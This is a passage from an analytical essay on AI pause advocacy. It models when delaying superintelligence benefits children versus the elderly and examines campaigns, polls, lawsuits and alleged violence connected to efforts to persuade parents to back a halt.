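*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drew fierce criticism. The mathematician Olle Häggström called accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances (Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*). In the forum discussion of the paper, Jan Kulveit objected that people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. He gave the examples of wanting their children to live happily and the world not to end. Another commenter said that the paper's ethical assumption settles the answer in advance, because if only existing people matter and only AI can make them nearly immortal, they should gamble a great deal on AI. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies, and that he wouldn't endorse it all things considered. He also warned readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

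Bostrom's yearly death rate of 2.5% is an average for the whole world population, including the very old. Children in rich countries die at a tiny fraction of that rate, so they lose far less by waiting. Bostrom acknowledges that the young can afford longer delays, but his main tables don't show how much longer.

### A ten-year delay for a child and a grandparent

A simpler calculation gives an idea. Let p be the extinction risk if developers build superintelligence now, q the risk if they build it after a delay, and s a person's chance of living through the delay. Suppose, as accelerationists do, that the benefits would dwarf anything in ordinary life, so that all that matters is whether the person gets to enjoy them. Without the delay, the chance of that is 1 − p. With it, the person has to survive the wait and then the launch, so the chance is s(1 − q). Delay is better for that person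 when

s(1 − q) > 1 − p.

Take p as 10%, close to Hubinger's estimate, and a delay of ten years. The survival chances below are round assumptions for a rich country:

| Person | Chance of surviving ten years | Delay is better if it cuts the risk from 10% to below |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year-old | 0.997 | 9.7% |
| 40-year-old parent | 0.97 | 7.2% |
| 80-year-old grandparent | under 0.5 | no level is low enough |

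The ten-year-old gains from waiting a decade if the work done in that time lowers the risk by only 0.3 percentage points. Bostrom puts the yearly death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries at 0.05–0.08%. Even if the child faced the higher rate throughout the decade, a fall of 0.7 points would be enough. The grandparent can't gain from waiting even if it removes the danger completely, because their chance of getting the benefits would drop from 90% with a launch now to less than 50%.

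The same method applies to Bostrom's case of a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year. After ten years the risk would be about 7%. Waiting that long would raise the ten-year-old's chance of enjoying the benefits from 80% to about 93%, but would lower it to about 72% for someone with Bostrom's average death rate.

The claim that children gain most from fast AI development conflates the benefits of superintelligence with the benefits of getting it quickly. Children may well gain most from superintelligence if it goes well, since they have the longest to enjoy it. But they gain least from getting it quickly. The old and the seriously ill have the most to gain from speed.

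Bostrom considers whether love within families changes the result. Grandparents may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but the young also want their parents and grandparents to live, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out. That may be true if we are adding up everybody's preferences, but they don't cancel out in the same way for a mother deciding what she owes her ten-year-old, even though she may also owe something to her 80-year-old father. Many grandfathers would refuse to let anyone gamble a grandchild's life for their sake. Bostrom also discusses the view that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little, which would give children a strong claim to caution. He rejects this view on the grounds that people may dislike the thought of extreme old age only because old age now brings illness and loneliness.

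Yudkowsky and Soares write that backing off from superintelligence is the best option both for people alive today and for the long-term future. This follows from how dangerous they think superintelligence is. If the risk of death from building it now were 95%, even an 80-year-old with a 40% chance of surviving the decade would gain from a delay that brought the risk below 87.5%. If the risk now were 10%, the interests of the old and the young would diverge, and a pause would require some people to give up their only chance of a much longer life.

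### What could reverse the result

Some children are in the grandparent's position, such as a ten-year-old whose illness leaves a one-in-ten chance of surviving the delay. Even healthy children, with a survival chance of 0.997, die at a rate of three per thousand over the decade. At that rate, about 7 million of 2.4 billion children would die, and the true number would be higher because many of them live in poor countries. Superintelligence might have saved some of these children. By comparison, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 24 million expected deaths among children.

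A delay also helps nobody if it leaves the risk unchanged (q equals p), and it makes everyone who might die while waiting worse off. For a healthy ten-year-old, though, waiting is worthwhile even if research removes only about 0.3% of the remaining risk each year, and Bostrom labels a rate of 1% "very slow". The case for waiting is stronger if more time would also make outcomes worse than death less likely. A commenter called cousin_it raised one such outcome that Bostrom's basic comparison leaves out, in which a few powerful people control superintelligence and keep everyone else in servitude.

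A bigger worry for a parent is that a pause might give the lead to less careful developers and so make q higher than p. Zuckerberg argues that delaying American models by even a month could let foreign ones race ahead. Bostrom writes that a pause could also backfire if governments exempted military projects, if hardware kept improving and caused a sudden jump in capability when the pause ended, or if a temporary halt became a permanent ban.

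How much this counts against a pause depends on how the pause is designed. Bostrom thinks a leading company could safely use up its lead on extra precautions, but that lead is now only a few months. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centers were idle.

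## Campaigns that address parents, and what is known of their effect

An enforceable pause would need strong public support, and some campaigners seek it from parents. Some warn that AI could kill everyone's children. Others warn about what chatbots already do to children, or about a childhood spent with machines instead of people. Parents may want quite different things depending on which warning persuades them.

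### What the pause groups tell parents

PauseAI mostly addresses people as citizens. It described its demonstration at the US Capitol on April 13, 2026 as a peaceful call for Congress "to protect their constituents" and asked people to help "ban unsafe AI". In *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an attendee at a PauseAI gathering reports that the group wants a US-China treaty to halt frontier AI, and public statements from politicians about extinction risk. Parents appear in the more lyrical writing. In *A future worth fighting for*, De Simone, who works for PauseAI US, lists "mothers hugging their children" among the things humanity could lose, along with lovers dancing and songs around a campfire, but doesn't suggest there that mothers have a duty of their own.

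ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, carries the headline "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". The group wants governments to prohibit superintelligence and asks visitors to write to their representatives. It says thousands of messages from "people like you" helped win the support of more than 125 British lawmakers.

The Future of Life Institute addresses parents more directly in its $8 million advertising campaign of February 2026, which Combs describes in *Protect what's human*. In one 60-second advertisement, a narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates "that shaped us", and whether they will be able to think for themselves. The narrator adds that machines can't raise children and that "we should have a say". Another advertisement, about the hands that built America, ends with "Protect what's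 human, regulate AI."

These advertisements warn of a poorer childhood and call for regulation. The institute has asked for more elsewhere. In October 2025 it gathered signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in", as quoted in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. A parent who agrees with the advertisements may never have heard of the proposed ban.

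Some parents' groups have allied with the pause movement. Parents RISE!, David's Legacy Foundation and Heat Initiative, which campaign for children's safety online, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement about keeping humans in charge of AI. So did PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, as well as a teachers' union and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Because the endorsers are so varied, the list is better evidence of a broad alliance than of how much any one group worries about extinction.

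### Parents who fear extinction

The warnings by Coxon and Hubinger in September 2026 made some parents fear for their children's lives. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a CNN article, describes the reaction of Molly Kinder, a mother of three who left the Brookings Institution to start an organization on AI and jobs. Kinder saw the warnings on social media a block from where she had just hugged her four-year-old goodbye. She knew the policy debate well, but said she "immediately reacted to it as a mother".

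*Ebeveynler Yapay Zeka Korkusuyla Yüzleşiyor* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish retelling of the story, describes what Kinder and other mothers did next. Kinder proposed an organization along the lines of "Mothers Against Catastrophic Risk", because she thinks the instinct to protect a child can move people to act. A mother from North Carolina went to Washington to press her representatives to stop AI development. Others looked for support in online forums, and some asked themselves what it meant to have brought children into such a world. Liz Black, a writer who lives near Philadelphia, had thought hard about climate change before having her son three and a half years ago, but not about superintelligence. She now feels that a group of people is holding everyone hostage, a complaint similar to Sherman's about consent.

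A reporter chose these few mothers because they were worried, so we can't infer from them how common the worry is. Their cases show that the appeal can work on someone who already knows the subject, and that fear for a child can lead a parent to lobby as well as lose sleep.

The name Kinder suggested recalls Mothers Against Drunk Driving, whose founder had lost a daughter to a drunk driver. Parents in that movement could point to particular deaths and to a law that might have prevented them. Parents worried about extinction have no such deaths to describe to Congress. The parents who can testify about harm from AI have suffered from products already on sale.

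### Extinction and present harms

Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI after her son took his own life following long conversations with a chatbot, and later settled out of court. She has testified to Congress and endorsed the Future of Life Institute's campaign. Her case gives lawmakers good reason to hold chatbot companies responsible for present harms, but it is not evidence that a future system will kill everyone.

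The same goes for AI in schools. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, and more than 260 organizations and experts want a five-year pause on generative AI products from preschool to the end of high school. During that time, schools would have to make sure that any such product:

- improves learning without doing pupils' thinking for them or getting in the way of human relationships;
- is safe, including for privacy and mental health;
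- isn't used for cheating;
- takes sufficient account of civil rights, ethics and the climate;
- never replaces a teacher.

One supporter, the teacher Emily Cherkin, compares the use of untested AI in class to a children's hospital prescribing an untested drug.

Fairplay's "pause" would stop children from using certain products at school, while Sherman's would stop companies from building stronger models. A parent can consistently want either one without the other. Every school in America could follow Fairplay's advice while OpenAI and Anthropic trained everything they had planned, and a halt to frontier development would leave today's chatbots in classrooms and on children's phones.

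Rules about present harms might slow frontier development indirectly. If lawsuits made chatbots less profitable, companies would have less money for training new models. This is part of what Sherman means by making unsafe AI bad for business. But a company could comply by keeping children off its products and continue its research.

Industry also uses the language of parenthood. OpenAI backed a California ballot initiative called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. In March 2026, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and a coalition of child-safety advocates asked the company to withdraw it. They argued that the initiative's protections for children were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. The coalition also wrote that a company with OpenAI's record should not write the rules. By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenage suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations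 linked to ChatGPT.

A company can propose a good law that also suits the company, but a limit on lawsuits is odd in a measure named after parents, because suing is one of the few things a parent can do alone after a child is harmed. Neither side of this dispute was arguing about whether to build superintelligence.

Campaigners who warn of extinction from AI have a practical reason to talk about present harms. In January 2026, Maxime Fournes, the new head of PauseAI's global organization, discussed job losses and harm to young people as ways to draw public attention to the larger danger, according to The AI Risk Network's notes to *For Humanity*. In March, Sherman spoke to Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation, a group of communications professionals who work on AI risk. They discussed Google Trends data, and the notes describe a "surprising finding" that searches about AI and children,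 AI and jobs, and AI and suicide were more common than searches about AI extinction.

The notes give no figures, and it is easy to read too much into the finding. A parent who searches for AI and children may be looking for a homework tutor, and searching for a topic doesn't mean supporting a policy. The conversation also took place six months before Coxon's resignation. The finding does suggest that a campaign about children would start with a larger audience than one about extinction, but it doesn't show whether that audience would come to support a halt.

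### What the polls can and can't tell us

Americans are worried about AI and support protecting children, but the poll results below don't measure support for halting AI development. Kalaycı cites a poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI could seriously threaten humanity's existence. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) reports that 81% of likely voters don't want Congress to stop states from enforcing their own laws on children's safety and privacy online. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a growing number of Americans think AI does more harm than good in education.

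When pollsters do ask about a halt, the answers depend heavily on the alternative offered. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) had 1,007 likely voters choose between policies, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. That September, Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported a poll on a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI development until guardrails were in place and to ban superintelligence completely.

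| Reported by | Date | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | October 2025 | Whether superhuman AI should ever be developed | 30% of Americans: never |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% for standards |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% for standards |
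| Common Dreams | September 2026 | The Sanders–Casar pause and ban | more than two-thirds of voters in favor |

The apparent contradiction between the last two rows may reflect a change in opinion over the summer, especially after Coxon's resignation. But the same voters could also have given both results on the same day. Someone who fears AI may welcome a pause when it is the only proposal offered, and still prefer safety standards when offered both. The Sanders–Casar pause also ends once guardrails exist, so it may appeal to people who mainly want the guardrails. The choice between standards and a ban is closer to Sherman's question, because respondents had to say whether they wanted a halt more than regulation, and about one in five did.

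None of these results compares parents with other adults. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) compares voters by party, age and gender, but age is a poor stand-in for having a child at home. The poll is also too small to reliably detect any but a large difference. If 300 of the 1,007 voters had children at home, a gap of up to about nine points between them and the rest could easily be due to chance, given the precision the institute reports.

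These polls also don't test whether mentioning children changes anyone's mind. A good test would randomly assign people to read about extinction, extinction as a threat to their children, present harms to children, or something unrelated. It would then ask them to choose between a halt and safety standards, and ask again some weeks later. Each group would need about 4,400 people to reliably detect an effect of three percentage points. Without such a test, campaigners who believe that parents are the best audience are relying on instinct, though it may well be a good one.

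Campaigns publish counts of what their supporters have done, but these don't show how many people the campaigns persuaded. ControlAI says it has helped people send over 195,000 messages to elected officials in the US, asking for a ban on superintelligence, and has held more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff. One person can write to several officials, and many of the senders may have agreed with ControlAI before they found its website. The $8 million the Future of Life Institute spent is even weaker evidence of persuasion, because it doesn't show what viewers concluded.

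### Fear, blurred messages and violence

Many critics think the appeal frightens parents about something that won't happen. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls Coxon's warning "absolutely preposterous". But if Hubinger's 10% figure is right, an accurate account of the danger would frighten any parent, and that fear would not be a reason to reject it.

Campaigners can still be criticized for what they leave out. In its headline about "top experts", ControlAI doesn't mention that LeCun, who is also one, disagrees. A parent who heard both sides might still be alarmed enough to act.

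The journalist Jacob Ward argued on *For Humanity* in December 2025 that talking only about extinction alienates the public. Sherman and Trippenbach considered whether the message "this isn't fair" might work better than "we're all going to die". It might, but unfairness is a complaint about who gains and who decides, and a company could answer it by sharing the profits while continuing the same research.

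Widening the message can also push the risk of extinction into the background. On February 28, 2026, PauseAI marched through London with a group called Pull the Plug and several others to ask the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to support an international pause in principle. One marcher, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, estimated the crowd at 300 and came away with mixed feelings. Speakers attacked monopolies and nuclear-powered data centers, and one of the hosts kept returning to threats to children, women and girls. Extinction came up only a few times. In a discussion afterwards, people at one table reported that they could all agree on wanting a way to hide the AI button in apps such as WhatsApp.

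A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied that the joint march had drawn more people without weakening the message much, and that someone who fears losing control to machines can come to fear extinction too. That may be true of some marchers. But a politician who saw the march could reasonably have concluded that the crowd wanted tighter rules on technology companies, and could have satisfied much of it without slowing frontier development. In *Memo*, Grace (November 2026) proposed a campaign designed to avoid this problem. Members of Firebell, as she calls it, would all endorse one statement, that AI poses a dire threat to humanity, and would spread the word. That would keep the message clear but leave open what anyone should do about the threat.

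The most serious criticism is that talk of imminent extinction can drive someone to violence. On April 10, 2026, a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the man had been a member of PauseAI's public online forum for two years. One of his 34 messages there read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He also asked in the forum of Stop AI, a separate group that protests at company offices, whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He was told it would, and he stopped posting.

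Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. PauseAI said none of his messages contained an explicit call to violence. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, said the group forbids violence and vets its volunteers. She had earlier expelled the two founders of Stop AI because they wanted to break the law in their protests. One of those founders later allegedly threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and Stop AI says it removed both men in 2025. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's current leaders, said peaceful organizing matters even more now because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

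Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticized the movement, accepted that Elmore has never advocated violence, but argued that apocalyptic talk can radicalize young, anxious followers even if it never explicitly calls for violence. Her example of raising the stakes was a 2024 documentary in which Sherman interviews Elmore. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thought ignoring their concerns could make extreme acts more likely.

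Two alleged cases can't show that warnings of extinction cause violence, or that peaceful groups prevent it. Weiss-Blatt's worry is still plausible, especially for campaigners who predict near-certain doom and give a deadline of a few years, because a listener who believes both may decide that elections and treaties are too slow. The two groups were asked about extinction in general, not about appeals to parents. But most people accept that a parent may use force to save a child, so a campaigner who tells parents that AI companies are killing their children needs to be especially clear that this doesn't justify attacking anyone.
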